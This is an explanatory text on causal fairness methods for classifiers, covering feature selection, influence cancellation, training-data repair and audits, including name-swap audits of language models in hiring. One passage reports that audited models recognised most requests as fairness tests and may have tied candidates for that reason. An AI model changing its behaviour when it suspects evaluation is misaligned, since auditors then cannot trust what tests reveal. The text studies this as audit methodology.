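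ε-IFair avoids the problem because it draws hobbies from Pr(h | g) when the graph has the ordering G, H, D. Its tests had a different limitation. Zuo and colleagues set each admissible variable only to its average value, whereas the fairness condition covers every value. A model could pass at the average and fail for applicants far from it.

### Common causes outside the records

All three methods assume that no hidden variable affects two or more of the recorded ones. Zuo and colleagues also assume that the records are not a biased selection of people. Li and colleagues leave hidden variables for future work.

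Without this assumption, the true graph may not be in the class, and the average and worst-case gaps may both be far from the true gap. Suppose gender has no causes, but family background affects both hobby and department and is missing from the records. Department may also affect hobby. We want to know how many people would play chess if everyone were in computer science.

Among men, 72% chose computer science and play chess, and 18% chose the other department. We do not know how many of that 18% would play if they were in computer science, so the share for all men is between 72% and 90%. Among women, 10% chose computer science and play chess, and 82% chose the other department, so their share is between 10% and 92%. Multiplying the difference between the men's and women's shares by 0.4 gives a gap between −0.08 and 0.32. The two orderings gave a range of 0.129 to 0.24, which was too narrow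 at both ends, and the true gap could favour women.

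## Building a classifier that satisfies the condition

Penalised training, as in the methods for partly known graphs, reduces violations of the fairness condition but rarely eliminates them. A developer who wants the condition to hold exactly can restrict the classifier's inputs, tune its weights so that influences offset each other, or change its training data.

| Route | What the developer needs | Main cost |
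|---|---|---|
| Choose the inputs | Knowledge of which features S influences other than through admissible variables | Loses whatever the excluded features predict |
| Cancel the influence | The graph and the strength of the arrows involved | Removes only the influence the developer targeted, and stops working if the strengths change |
| Repair the training records | A list of admissible variables, and records that include every relevant variable | Works only if the trained program closely matches the repaired records |

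### Choosing the inputs

By the path theorem, a classifier that uses only admissible variables and variables not downstream of S is justifiably fair. The admissions example shows that this restriction can lower accuracy. Suppose a committee made past decisions with the original classifier's probabilities, 0.4 + 0.4H − 0.2D, and the college trains a program to predict those decisions. A program that uses hobby and department can predict 63.6% of them correctly. If only department is admissible and the program uses nothing else, it can predict at most 52.8% correctly.

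The department-only program also learns to favor computer science applicants, giving them a 52.8% chance and everyone else 47.2%, even though the committee marked computer science down by 20 points. Chess players apply to computer science so often that department stands in for hobby, much as a degree stood in for gender in the résumé example. The program still passes because justifiable fairness restricts which paths an influence may take, not the reasons a program weights those paths as it does.

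#### Finding safe features by testing

A college that does not know the graph can use independence tests to look for safe features. Galhotra and colleagues designed a two-phase procedure of this kind for developers adding new columns to an existing dataset.

1. Keep a feature if it is independent of S given some set of admissible variables, which may be empty.
2. From the remaining features, keep any that is independent of the label Y given the admissible variables and the features from phase 1.

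A feature from phase 1 carries no information about S beyond what the admissible variables carry. Under faithfulness, every directed path from S to the feature therefore passes through an admissible variable, so a classifier that uses these features is justifiably fair. In the admissions example with department admissible, hobby fails both phases because it depends on gender, whether or not department is known, and helps predict the decision.

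The tests can also reject a safe feature. Suppose gender and qualification both affect department, and department and qualification both affect an interview score. The score then depends on gender through department. Conditioning on department blocks that path but, because department is a collider, also connects gender to the score through qualification. The score therefore fails phase 1, and it fails phase 2 if it helps to predict the label. Yet if someone set the department, gender would have no influence on the score. Galhotra and colleagues prove that such safe features exist and say that identifying them requires an intervention.

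Phase 2 is harder to justify, because the best possible predictor ignores the features that this phase adds. Galhotra and colleagues reply that practical classifiers can still use these features, and found that several contributed to their trained models' predictions. But their proof that the features are safe assumes that the classifier ignores them, so a developer who wants the guarantee is better off stopping after phase 1.

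#### Testing features in groups

With hundreds of features, some tests will find a dependence by chance. A faster version of the procedure, GrpSel, tests all the features together, keeps them all if the group passes, and otherwise splits the group in half at random and tests each half. The table gives the number of tests on real data and the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information S adds about the labels or the decisions once the admissible variables are known (zero means none).

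| Data (protected attribute) | Tests one by one | Tests in groups | Information about S in the labels | Information about S in the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical survey, one admissible variable (race) | 343 | 247 | 0.015 | 0.0 |
| US medical survey, two admissible variables (race) | 420 | 390 | 0.014 | 0.0 |
| German credit (age) | 525 | 81 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| COMPAS (race) | 257 | 83 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
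| Adult (gender) | 125 | 23 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

On 1,000 synthetic records with 1,000 features, testing the features one by one wrongly dropped about 47 that were independent of S, while testing them in groups wrongly dropped fewer than five. When records are few, a test can also miss a real dependence, which is more worrying for fairness because the procedure then keeps an unsafe feature.

An advantage of choosing inputs over the other routes is that it does not depend on how strong the influences are. Galhotra and colleagues changed the strength of some arrows in their test data, so that S affected the outcome differently from before. Their classifiers still had no difference in error rates between the groups, whereas the difference grew by up to 15% with methods that alter the training data.

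### Cancelling the influence

Kilbertus and colleagues let a classifier keep a feature that a proxy affects, provided that the classifier's own use of the proxy offsets the effect. In their example, the protected attribute S affects a proxy P and a feature X, the proxy also affects X, and a program computes a score R from P and X. All the equations are linear, with independent noise terms N:

P = α_P S + N_P,  X = α_X S + βP + N_X,  R = λ_P P + λ_X X.

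The procedure chooses the weights λ_P and λ_X in four steps.

1. Set the proxy, replacing its equation with P = p.
2. Substitute the equation for X into the score, which gives R = (λ_P + λ_X β)p + λ_X(α_X S + N_X).
3. Require R to have the same distribution for every p. The coefficient of p must then be zero, so λ_P = −λ_X β.
4. Train the program under this constraint. The score becomes R = λ(X − βP), and the data determine λ.

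The score still contains α_X S, the influence of S that bypasses the proxy. The benevolent default allows this.

The classifier that offset chess players' choice of department with an 8-point bonus has the same form, since 0.5 + 0.08H − 0.2D equals 0.5 − 0.2(D − 0.4H). Here β is 0.4 because playing chess raises the share who apply to computer science by 40 points. But department is a yes-or-no variable, so subtracting 0.4H equalises only its average. Equal averages are enough when the chance of admission is a linear function of D − 0.4H. A program that admitted everyone with D − 0.4H above 0.5 would admit all computer science applicants and nobody else. It would therefore admit 70% of applicants if everyone plays chess and 30% if no one does. Kilbertus and colleagues' guarantee covers any function of X − βP only if the proxy shifts X by a fixed amount for everyone.

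#### Why a regression gives the wrong β

Regressing X on P usually gives the wrong estimate of β, because the estimate also includes the association that S creates between P and X. A classifier that uses the residual, the part of X that P does not predict, therefore usually fails to satisfy the condition.

Let α_P = α_X = 1 and β = 2, and let S and both noise terms have variance 1. The variance of P is then 2 and its covariance with X is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, so the regression slope is 5/2 = 2.5. After the intervention P = p, the residual is

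X − 2.5P = S + 2p + N_X − 2.5p = S + N_X − 0.5p.

Raising the proxy by one unit therefore lowers the score by half a unit. The regression has overcorrected.

An auditor would not find the mistake in the records. The residual X − 2.5P is uncorrelated with P by construction, whereas the correct score, X − 2P, has a correlation of 0.5 with P. An auditor who looked only at correlations would therefore accept the residual and reject the correct score.

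The same thing happens in the admissions example. In the records, 82% of chess players and 18% of other applicants choose computer science, so a regression gives 0.64 instead of 0.4. The bonus for playing chess would be 12.8 points instead of 8. With that bonus, players and non-players in the records would get in at equal rates, but the admission rate would be 4.8 points higher if everyone played chess than if no one did.

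In the linear example, including S in the regression gives the correct slope of 2. This requires records of S and of anything else that affects both P and X. Kilbertus and colleagues note that estimating such effects is difficult in general, and they did not test their procedure on data.

#### Equal totals, unequal treatment

Cancellation is riskier when the intervention is on gender itself. If a developer adjusts only the penalty for computer science until intervening on gender produces no gap, the result is the classifier with the heavier penalty, 0.4 + 0.4H − 0.375D.

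The gap is still 0.24 when the college also sets department. The heavier penalty only offsets men's advantage from chess with a disadvantage shared by women who apply to computer science. A woman who applies there and does not play chess had a 20% chance under the original classifier and now has a 2.5% chance.

The balance also depends on the share of women who play chess. If that share rose from 20% to 40%, the same classifier would put women 5 points ahead. A classifier that used only department would remain justifiably fair, with department admissible, regardless of how many people play chess.

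Kilbertus and colleagues also try to cancel only the influence that avoids a resolving variable. They replace the proxy in their example with a resolving variable E, so that S affects E and X, and E affects X. A program that reads only E and X cannot offset the direct influence of S on X, so it has to give X no weight. That also discards the part of X that comes from E, which the program was allowed to use.

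The solution is to let the program read S and give it the weight −λ_X α_X. In the admissions example where department is a resolving variable, this weight is the 24-point bonus for women described earlier, given in both departments. The bonus closes the gap under the intervention, but the program then treats identical applications differently by gender, which an American court could regard as disparate treatment.

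### Repairing the training records

Salimi and colleagues change the training data and leave the learning program as it is. Their system, Capuchin, adds and deletes records until a particular independence holds. A developer can then train any program on the resulting data. The user lists the admissible variables but does not have to supply a graph.

The required independence can be stated using a variable's Markov boundary, the smallest set of other variables conditional on which it is independent of all the rest. For the original admissions classifier, the Markov boundary of Ŷ is {H, D}, because gender reveals nothing more about the decision once hobby and department are known. A classifier passes Salimi and colleagues' graph-free test for justifiable fairness if the Markov boundary of its decision contains only admissible variables.

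The boundary of Ŷ depends on a classifier that does not exist yet, so the paper derives a condition on the training labels. A denotes the admissible variables and I denotes the inadmissible ones.

1. Suppose that, in the training records, Y is independent of I given A. Then Pr(Y | a, i) = Pr(Y | a).
2. Suppose that the classifier reproduces the probabilities in those records, so that Pr(Ŷ | a, i) ≈ Pr(Y | a, i). Salimi and colleagues call this a "reasonable classifier".
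3. Together these give Pr(Ŷ | a, i) ≈ Pr(Y | a). The inadmissible inputs make no difference, and the boundary of Ŷ lies within A.

The formal statement needs a correction if S is among the features, because Salimi and colleagues define I to exclude S. Suppose the records contain only gender, department and the decision, department is admissible, and the committee admitted all the men and none of the women. I is then empty, so the condition holds trivially, yet a classifier that uses gender would learn to admit only men. S therefore has to count as inadmissible, and the condition becomes Y ⊥ (S, I) | A, where ⊥ means "is independent of". Salimi and colleagues enforce this version in their experiments.

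#### A repair by hand

Salimi and colleagues illustrate the repair with a table of eight abstract records, which we can read as applicants. Seven apply to the same department, and the eighth applies elsewhere and needs no change. The repair should make the decision independent of hobby within the department.

| | Non-players admitted | Non-players rejected | Players admitted | Players rejected | Admission rate |
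|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 60% of non-players, 100% of players |
| Published repair | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% of both |
| Delete the rejected non-players | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 100% of both |
| Delete the players | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 60% of non-players, no players left |
| Independent coupling | 3.57 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 71% of both |

The published repair deletes one admitted non-player and one admitted player and adds a rejected player. The stated aim is to make as few changes as possible, but two changes would be enough instead of three. Both two-change repairs produce worse training data, though. In one, the department admits everyone. The other contains no chess players, so a program trained on it cannot learn how to treat them.

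Independent coupling avoids this by multiplying the margins. Of the seven applicants, five do not play and five got in, so the number of admitted non-players becomes 5 × 5/7 = 3.57. Fractional counts can serve as weights. The department's admission rate stays at 5/7 and its share of players at 2/7.

Capuchin's other methods look for a repair closer to the original records. One searches for the nearest table whose rows are proportional to each other, which is what independence means here. Another turns the repair into a MaxSAT logic problem, with a true-or-false variable for each record that could appear. Hard rules enforce the independence, and soft rules favour leaving each record as it was. A solver satisfies all the hard rules and as many soft ones as it can. Including only a fraction of the hard rules gives a partial repair.

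#### Results on census data

Salimi and colleagues tested Capuchin on the Adult records, with gender as the protected attribute and high income as the label. They treated attributes such as age, education, occupation and hours of work as admissible, and marital status as inadmissible. The records often give household income for married people, and more of the men are married, so marital status distorts the comparison between men's and women's incomes.

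They measured discrimination by comparing the odds of a positive prediction for men and women with the same admissible characteristics. Every repair method reduced this measure for all three kinds of classifier tested. A partial MaxSAT repair removed almost half of the measured discrimination and cost one percentage point of accuracy. What remained after repair was usually not statistically significant and generally favoured women. (On COMPAS, the other two methods did better than MaxSAT.)

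The measure conditions on admissible variables instead of setting them. In the admissions example, the same kind of comparison gave a gap of 0.129, but the true gap was 0.24. Halving the measured discrimination therefore does not necessarily halve the interventional gap.

The repaired records also gave much higher accuracy than dropping gender and marital status, because the repair was incomplete. Salimi and colleagues give the same explanation. After a complete repair, the best prediction depends only on the admissible variables, so a program trained on those variables alone can do just as well. A complete repair is still useful to an organisation that has to publish all its columns and cannot control who trains on them.

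#### How reasonable a classifier has to be

The guarantee depends on step 2 of the derivation, and ordinary classifiers can fail it in several ways.

A cut-off can turn a small error in estimated admission rates into a large difference in who gets in. Suppose that in the repaired records half of a department's applicants get in, whatever their hobby. A program estimates 50.5% for players and 49.5% for non-players, each off by half a percentage point. If the college then admits everyone above 50%, it admits every player and no one else. If everyone applied to that department, 80% of men and 20% of women would get in. A partial repair leaves small differences of this kind in the records.

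**Models that are too simple.** Suppose a third of people are young, a third middle-aged and a third old, and only the middle-aged have high incomes. Of the middle-aged, 80% are married, compared with 20% of the others. Income is independent of marriage given age, so the records need no repair. But a linear model cannot represent income that peaks in middle age, so the best one gives age no weight and assigns married people a score of 0.67 and unmarried people 0.11, at every age. If gender affects who marries, it then influences the score through marriage, a variable that repairing the records is supposed to make useless.

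The classifier must also take all the admissible variables as inputs. If it is trained on the repaired admissions records without department, hobby becomes informative about admission again, because it helps predict which department an applicant chose.

The independence may not hold for new applicants. Salimi and colleagues show that it does if people with the same admissible characteristics have the same mix of protected and inadmissible characteristics as in the repaired records. Independent coupling preserves this mix exactly, while the other methods preserve it only approximately.

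### Repairing larger datasets

Capuchin enforces one independence and may distort other relationships in the data. *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) gives the example of a company that favours men for manual work. A repair could remove the bias by editing the records so that every man is recorded as strong and every woman as weak. Hiring would then depend only on strength, but the data would no longer describe real people.

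CausalPre keeps the distribution of everything except the label and draws new labels from the permitted attributes. With W for attributes that have nothing to do with S, the target is

Pr(s, i, a, w) · Pr(y | a, w).

If we count W as admissible, this is the distribution that independent coupling already produces. CausalPre adds a way to estimate it when there are many attributes. Twenty attributes with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to count, so CausalPre divides the attributes into small overlapping groups, putting strongly related ones together, and generates new records one group at a time. The label gets its own group, which otherwise contains only permitted attributes.

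This makes CausalPre much faster. On 196,130 census records with 28 attributes, it finished within two minutes, while Capuchin's MaxSAT method had not finished after eight hours. On 60 million synthetic records, Capuchin's matrix method ran out of memory at 20 attributes, while CausalPre handled 70. On Adult, CausalPre also distorted the data less than half as much as the matrix method, and AUC was 1.67% higher on average. Zheng and colleagues left independent coupling out of the comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement comes from the target and how much from the estimation.

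A perfectly reasonable classifier trained on a perfect repair would not use the protected or inadmissible attributes. In practice, measured discrimination on the large census dataset fell by 77% for logistic regression, 69% for a random forest and 59% for a neural network, with less than 0.7% loss of AUC. Zheng and colleagues attribute the differences to more flexible models picking up finer correlations, including accidental ones. When they mixed the repaired distribution with the original, even 1% of the original could leave some discrimination on Adult and the large census dataset.

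### Ambiguous and missing attributes

All these repairs assume that someone can sort the attributes into admissible and inadmissible, and that the data includes the important ones. In *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026) consider what to do when these assumptions fail. A postcode may reveal a borrower's race, but it may also show that the borrower lives in a town whose only factory is about to close. A cautious lender would label the postcode inadmissible and lose the information about the factory. In another example, a university wants to predict which students will succeed. Test scores depend heavily on family background, but a high score from a student from a poor family may also reflect resilience, which is not in the data.

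Their system, LatentPre, adds a hidden attribute L to the model. L affects the label and some of the inadmissible attributes but is independent of S, so it could represent the local economy or a student's resilience.

1. Find the inadmissible attributes that appear to affect the label directly, and split them into two groups that are as unrelated as possible given the other attributes.
2. Remove the arrows between the two groups and from both groups to the label, and let L affect each group and the label. With three separate signs of L, the data can in general determine its role.
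3. Estimate L by alternating between guessing its value for each record and refitting the model to those guesses.
4. Generate new records from the fitted model and delete the column for L.

To test this, Zheng and colleagues either relabelled useful attributes as inadmissible or deleted them. They did this to one attribute each in Adult and COMPAS and to six in the large census dataset. The table shows the average reduction in measured discrimination and the loss of AUC.

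| Data | Ambiguous attributes: discrimination removed | Loss of AUC | Missing attributes: discrimination removed | Loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80% | 0.2% | 75% | 0.4% |
| COMPAS | 46% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Large census dataset | 77% | 4.2% | 83% | 2.6% |

With ambiguous attributes, AUC on the large census dataset was still 2.2% higher on average than with the best competing method.

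The argument that the result is fair has a gap, though. In the repaired data, S affects the label only through admissible attributes. But a classifier cannot see the label and has to infer it from the inadmissible attributes, which S also affects. Suppose half the students come from rich families, half are resilient, and the two are independent. A student succeeds exactly when she is resilient, and gets a high score if she is rich or resilient. The labels are fair, since half of the rich and half of the poor succeed.

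Two-thirds of students with high scores succeed, and none with low scores do. Every rich student has a high score, compared with half of the poor students. A program that uses only the score therefore predicts a two-thirds chance of success for rich students and an average chance of one-third for poor students. If it also uses family background, the averages are equal, but it predicts a 100% chance for a poor student with a high score and 50% for a rich student with the same score. If no variables are admissible, both programs fail justifiable fairness, the first when we intervene on background alone and the second when we intervene on both background and score.

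Zheng and colleagues attribute the weaker results on COMPAS to its small size and to flexible classifiers that rely on accidental correlations. Generating more records from the same fitted model reduced the neural network's discrimination score to 0.30, where zero means no discrimination. But more records would not help in the student example, because LatentPre adds L to preserve the correlation between score and success.

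## Auditing a classifier already in use

An auditor who can run a classifier on made-up cases can measure how the output changes when one input changes and all the others stay the same. The auditor can also measure how decisions would change if someone set the attribute in the world and people's other features changed in response.

### Changing an entry and changing the world

Changing one entry in a classifier's input while holding the rest fixed is an intervention on all the inputs. The surgery removes every arrow into them, so their causes, including any hidden cause they share, do not matter. The auditor needs access to the program but no causal graph. Changing the attribute in the world, rather than in the classifier's input, does require a graph, because the auditor has to work out how the other features would respond.

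The table applies both tests to the original admissions classifier.

| Change | Effect on the admission rate if only the entry changes | Effect if someone sets the attribute in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, from woman to man | 0 | +11.2 points |
| Hobby, from no chess to chess | +40 points | +32 points |
| Department, from the other department to computer science | −20 points | −20 points |

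The classifier doesn't take gender as an input, so changing the gender entry on the form has no effect. The 11.2 points come entirely from hobby and department. Chess adds fewer points when people actually take it up than when only the form is changed, because taking it up also changes where they apply. The two figures for department are the same because department affects no other input.

The entry test is for an applicant who asks whether the program would have treated the same application differently with another gender on it. The test in the world is for a college that wants to know whether its admission rate would differ if all its applicants were men or all were women, with the hobbies and choices that would follow. A college that gets 0 on the entry test can say that its program doesn't use gender, but the program may still disadvantage women through chess.

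Conversely, the classifier that gives chess players an 8-point bonus to offset their choice of department has no gap when someone sets hobby in the world, but fails the entry test for hobby by 8 points.

In either test, changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, as they do for the program that admits men who play chess and women who do not. An auditor should therefore also count how many decisions change.

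### Swapping names on résumés

Researchers apply the entry test to language models by submitting the same résumé under different names, as economists have long done with human employers. A name is a proxy for race and gender, so these audits estimate Pr(Ŷ | do(name = n)), the distribution of predictions when the name on the form is set to n and the rest of the résumé stays fixed.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. For each posting they made four pairs of candidates who differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. Each model was given one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview. The table shows results for three of the models, each tested on 24,024 pairs.

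| Model | Yes rate for White names minus rate for Black names | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 points | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 points | 15.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 points | 2.3% |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White names. The later models either favoured Black names or had no detectable gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no detectable gap for race or gender.

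The last column shows changes that cancel out in the averages. Llama-3.1-8B favoured the Black name in about 2,180 pairs and the White name in about 1,460, so changing the name changed the decision five times as often as the average gap suggests. Every model from 2024 onwards, including those with no detectable gap, changed its answer in at least 2.3% of pairs. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with race, since two White names might also get different answers. The audit included no same-race pairs, so it cannot separate these changes from those caused by race.

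Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They put 40 names on 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 medical emergency cases, and asked the models for a score, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. They planned 36 comparisons between groups, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the yes rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points in favour of White names to 0.2 points in favour of Black names.

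A null result is informative only if the audit could have found a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting disparities of known size in the emergency rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. The order in which candidates were listed affected the rankings about as much as their names did, or more, and being listed first raised a candidate 0.11 places.

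Vohra and Ravikiran's audit also shows how a name swap can stop being an intervention. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of the cases, the models seemed to score Black names 0.32 points lower than White names. But this comparison only observed which names went with which scores, and the Black names in that subset happened to be on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

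In side-by-side swaps, where the four candidates in a ranking had identical applications apart from the name, the models tied them every time. When the models were asked what the request was for, their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases, so they may have tied the candidates because the request looked like a test. But they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may instead reflect identical qualifications. In either case, the ties don't show an auditor how the models would rank realistic candidates.

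#### What a new name changes

Changing an applicant's name can change their apparent class as well as their apparent race. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of language models in decision-making tasks, four models rated what each name signalled. All four recognised the intended race every time. One model also associated 93% of the Black-coded names with lower social status, while another associated none of them with it, and no model associated any White-coded name with it. Part of a name's effect could therefore be an effect of perceived class, to an extent that differs between models.

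Everything else on the résumé stays the same, including details that reveal the applicant's group. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), 18 models given résumés without names inferred gender mainly from leisure and extracurricular activities, and ethnicity largely from the languages listed. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine models on 620 résumés with identical language entries. The models still identified the applicant's ethnic or cultural group about 76% of the time on average. Their scores hardly differed between groups, however, so a model can recognise a group without using it in its decisions.

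In the admissions example, putting a man's name on a woman's application would leave her hobby and department unchanged. A name-swapping audit would find no effect, just like the entry test for gender, and would miss the gap of 11.2 points. Changing only the name can also make an application look inconsistent. Salimi and colleagues give "captain of the women's chess team" as an example of a hobby that reveals gender. An application that lists this hobby under a man's name may get a different answer because of the mismatch.

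### When the inputs are hidden

Some auditors have only records of past decisions and cannot run the program. Salimi and colleagues had this problem with COMPAS, the tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, because they could not see which inputs it used. They proposed the ratio of observational discrimination (ROD), a measure that uses only the records.

Let S=1 be the protected group and a the values of the admissible variables that belong to the decision's Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that carries all the recorded information about the decision. Write p₀ for Pr(Ŷ=1 | S=0, a) and p₁ for Pr(Ŷ=1 | S=1, a). Then

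ROD = [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] / [p₁ / (1 − p₁)].

For each value a of the admissible characteristics, the auditor divides the odds of a positive decision in the unprotected group by the odds in the protected group, then combines the resulting ratios. A ratio of 1 means no observed difference.

In the admissions example, women are the protected group and department is the only admissible variable. Among applicants who chose computer science, the classifier admits 55.1% of the men and 42.2% of the women, so the odds of admission are 1.23 and 0.73, a ratio of 1.68. The ratio is also 1.68 in the other department. If the college set the department for everyone, the odds ratio would be 2.79 in either department. The ratio from the records correctly shows that the classifier favors men, but it greatly understates the difference.

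The ratio can also raise a false alarm. College II admits people purely on their qualifications, yet its department B admits 44.4% of men and 20% of women. If the records omit qualifications, the ratio there is 3.2, even though setting the department by intervention would leave no gap between men and women.

#### The COMPAS result

Salimi and colleagues compared Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, using records from 2013 and 2014. They treated age, prior convictions and the severity of the charge as admissible, and calculated the ratio once for actual reoffending and once for a high COMPAS score.

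| Outcome | 95% interval for the ratio, white odds divided by Black odds | The same interval, Black odds divided by white odds |
|---|---|---|
| Actually reoffended | 0.7 to 0.9 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| High COMPAS score | 0.3 to 0.5 | 2.0 to 3.3 |

The score therefore differs more between the groups than reoffending does. Salimi and colleagues conclude that COMPAS overestimated the odds of reoffending by a factor close to 2 and that the scores are "highly racially biased". The midpoints of the two intervals, 0.8 and 0.4, give a factor of 2, but the endpoints allow anything from 1.4 to 3. A ratio between groups also cannot show whether the score overstated the risk for Black defendants or understated it for white defendants.

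To read the ratio causally, we have to accept the list of admissible variables and assume faithfulness, which rules out a ratio of 1 produced by influences that cancel. We also have to assume that the records contain whatever else connects race with the score. This last assumption is doubtful for COMPAS, and an invented example shows how much the causal reading depends on it.

Suppose that among defendants with the same age, convictions and charge, 70% of those without a job reoffend, compared with 30% of those with one. The records omit employment. If 60% of the Black defendants and 40% of the white defendants have no job, then 54% and 46% reoffend, and the odds ratio, white to Black, is 0.73. A program that correctly estimates everyone's risk from employment and labels risks above 50% "high" gives high scores to 60% of the Black defendants and 40% of the white defendants, for an odds ratio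 of 0.44.

Both ratios lie within the intervals for COMPAS, yet this program does not read race or overestimate any group's risk. Its cut-off turns a modest difference in risk into a larger difference in scores. The program could still be discriminatory if race affects employment and employment is not admissible, but we cannot tell from the ratios alone whether it is.

### Dividing the gap by route

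An auditor who has both the program and a graph can separate the effect of an entry from the effect of the features that respond to it. Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* for programs that flag bank transfers as suspicious. Because real records are confidential, they used about five million simulated transfers. They added the sending account's country as the protected attribute, and a measure of each account's activity, which the country could influence.

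They then compared each of 21 countries with the United States. The direct effect is the change in the flag rate when the country changes but activity stays as it would be for the United States. The indirect effect is the further change when activity changes too. The table gives the median of each effect across the countries, as a fraction of the rate at which the program would flag transfers if they all came from the United States.

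| Program | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | −0.01 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| GNN-GIN, a neural network that uses links between accounts | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| GNN-PNA, another network of this kind | 0.09 | −0.15 | −0.06 |

XGBoost repeats the pattern of the admissions classifier. Changing only the country entry has almost no effect for the median country, but letting activity respond raises the number of flags by about half. In absolute terms this is some 12 extra flags per 10,000 transfers. (The paper prints the program's base rate as 0.248, which fits its other figures only if it is a percentage.)

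The medians hide extreme cases, so an auditor should report the effect for each value of the attribute separately. For transfers labelled as coming from Saudi Arabia, for example, the direct effect in GNN-GIN is 5.90, which means the program would flag almost seven times as many. The data are simulated, so the results for each country label are not evidence about the real country.

To calculate the indirect effect, Multerer and colleagues also had to estimate how country affects activity, and their regression accounted for 80% of the variation. Their graph is harder to accept, because it assumes that country affects no other feature, including the currency of a transfer, even though they inferred some banks' countries from the currencies used. Under this assumption, setting the country to the United States leaves a transfer in its original currency, which mixes the entry test with the test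 in the world. They acknowledge that country probably influences other features too.

#### Automated reports

Software can now do most of this work. FairMind, the tool that Berarducci and colleagues applied to US census data, treats every variable other than the protected attribute and the outcome as either a confounder or a mediator, which carries part of the attribute's effect on the outcome. After the calculation, a language model writes a report on the results. The tool analyses the labels in a dataset, so an auditor would have to replace them with the classifier's decisions.

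The calculation's accuracy depends on the roles assigned to the variables. Listing hobby as a confounder instead of a mediator reverses the sign of the admissions gap, just as reversing the arrow between gender and hobby did, and the tool would produce an equally fluent report either way.

#### Dropping the protected attribute

A developer may respond to a bad audit by removing the protected attribute from the inputs. This guarantees a result of 0 on the entry test for that attribute, but it can widen or narrow gaps between groups. Removing gender closes the gap in the classifier with a 20-point bonus for men. The admissions classifier that gives women a 24-point bonus has no gap when the college sets department, and removing gender creates a 24-point gap.

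*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the effect of removing an attribute depends on the causal graph.

1. They learned partly directed graphs from six datasets.
2. They generated artificial records from different fully directed graphs that fit the same independences.
3. They trained classifiers on these records with and without the protected attribute.
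4. They compared the change in the gap between the groups' true positive rates. This rate is the share of people with a favourable label who also get a favourable prediction.

The paper's text reports that, on the Adult census records, removing sex narrowed the gap by 0.13 under one graph and widened it by 0.09 under another, but its table of results gives different figures. In the table, the gap for decision trees widened by 0.06 under one graph and narrowed by 0.06 under the other, while the gap for logistic regression narrowed under both, by 0.01 and 0.47. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, although its direction does change between graphs for some classifiers.

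These are also extreme cases, because Monjezi and colleagues searched for graphs that disagreed as much as possible. On the original records, removing sex narrowed the gap by 0.09. An auditor who saw only that result could easily have concluded that the practice was safe.

### Signs of an unreliable audit

The simplest warning sign is a small number of cases for some value of the attribute. In the test on student grades by Zuo and colleagues, the unfairness measure was calculated from 19 women and 20 men. For a yes-or-no decision with rates near 50%, the gap between groups of that size has a margin of error of about ±31 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the admissions gap of 11.2 points, an auditor would need about 310 men and 310 women.

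Weighting reduces the effective sample size further. When the college weights its 500 chess players to estimate what the admission rate would be if everyone played, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 320 equally weighted people.

An audit of a language model can send thousands of requests and still test only a few names. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) used 5,400 requests per run to compare how models judged startup founders from six origin groups. Each group had only six names, a limitation the paper acknowledges, and repeating a request does not add any. If the effects of individual names had a standard deviation of 2 points, a comparison between two groups would have a margin of error of about 2.3 points, however many requests the auditor sent.

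Running many tests causes a different problem, because about one in 20 will look significant by chance when there is no effect. Two of the gaps that Gao and colleagues found in favour of Black names, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, were no longer significant after correction for testing 14 models. Their results also show that an audit of one version of a model is weak evidence about the next. Among OpenAI's models, the gap was 2.12 points in favour of White names in GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.61 points in favour of Black names in GPT-4o-mini, while GPT-5.4-mini had no detectable gap.

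If an audit claims to measure what would happen in the world, readers should look for the graph and for results under other plausible graphs. An auditor can check whether the records contradict the independences the graph implies, but a graph can pass this check and still be wrong, as with the arrow between gender and hobby. The auditor should therefore also report how much the result changes when doubtful arrows are reversed. If the result changes sign, the audit has not established which group the classifier favours.

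A missing or inconsistent list of admissible variables is just as serious. Salimi and colleagues list age as admissible for COMPAS, but when they state the result, they describe defendants with the same prior convictions and severity of charges without mentioning age, so a reader cannot tell whether the comparison is between people of the same age. In the admissions example, the gap changes sign depending on whether department or hobby is the only admissible variable.
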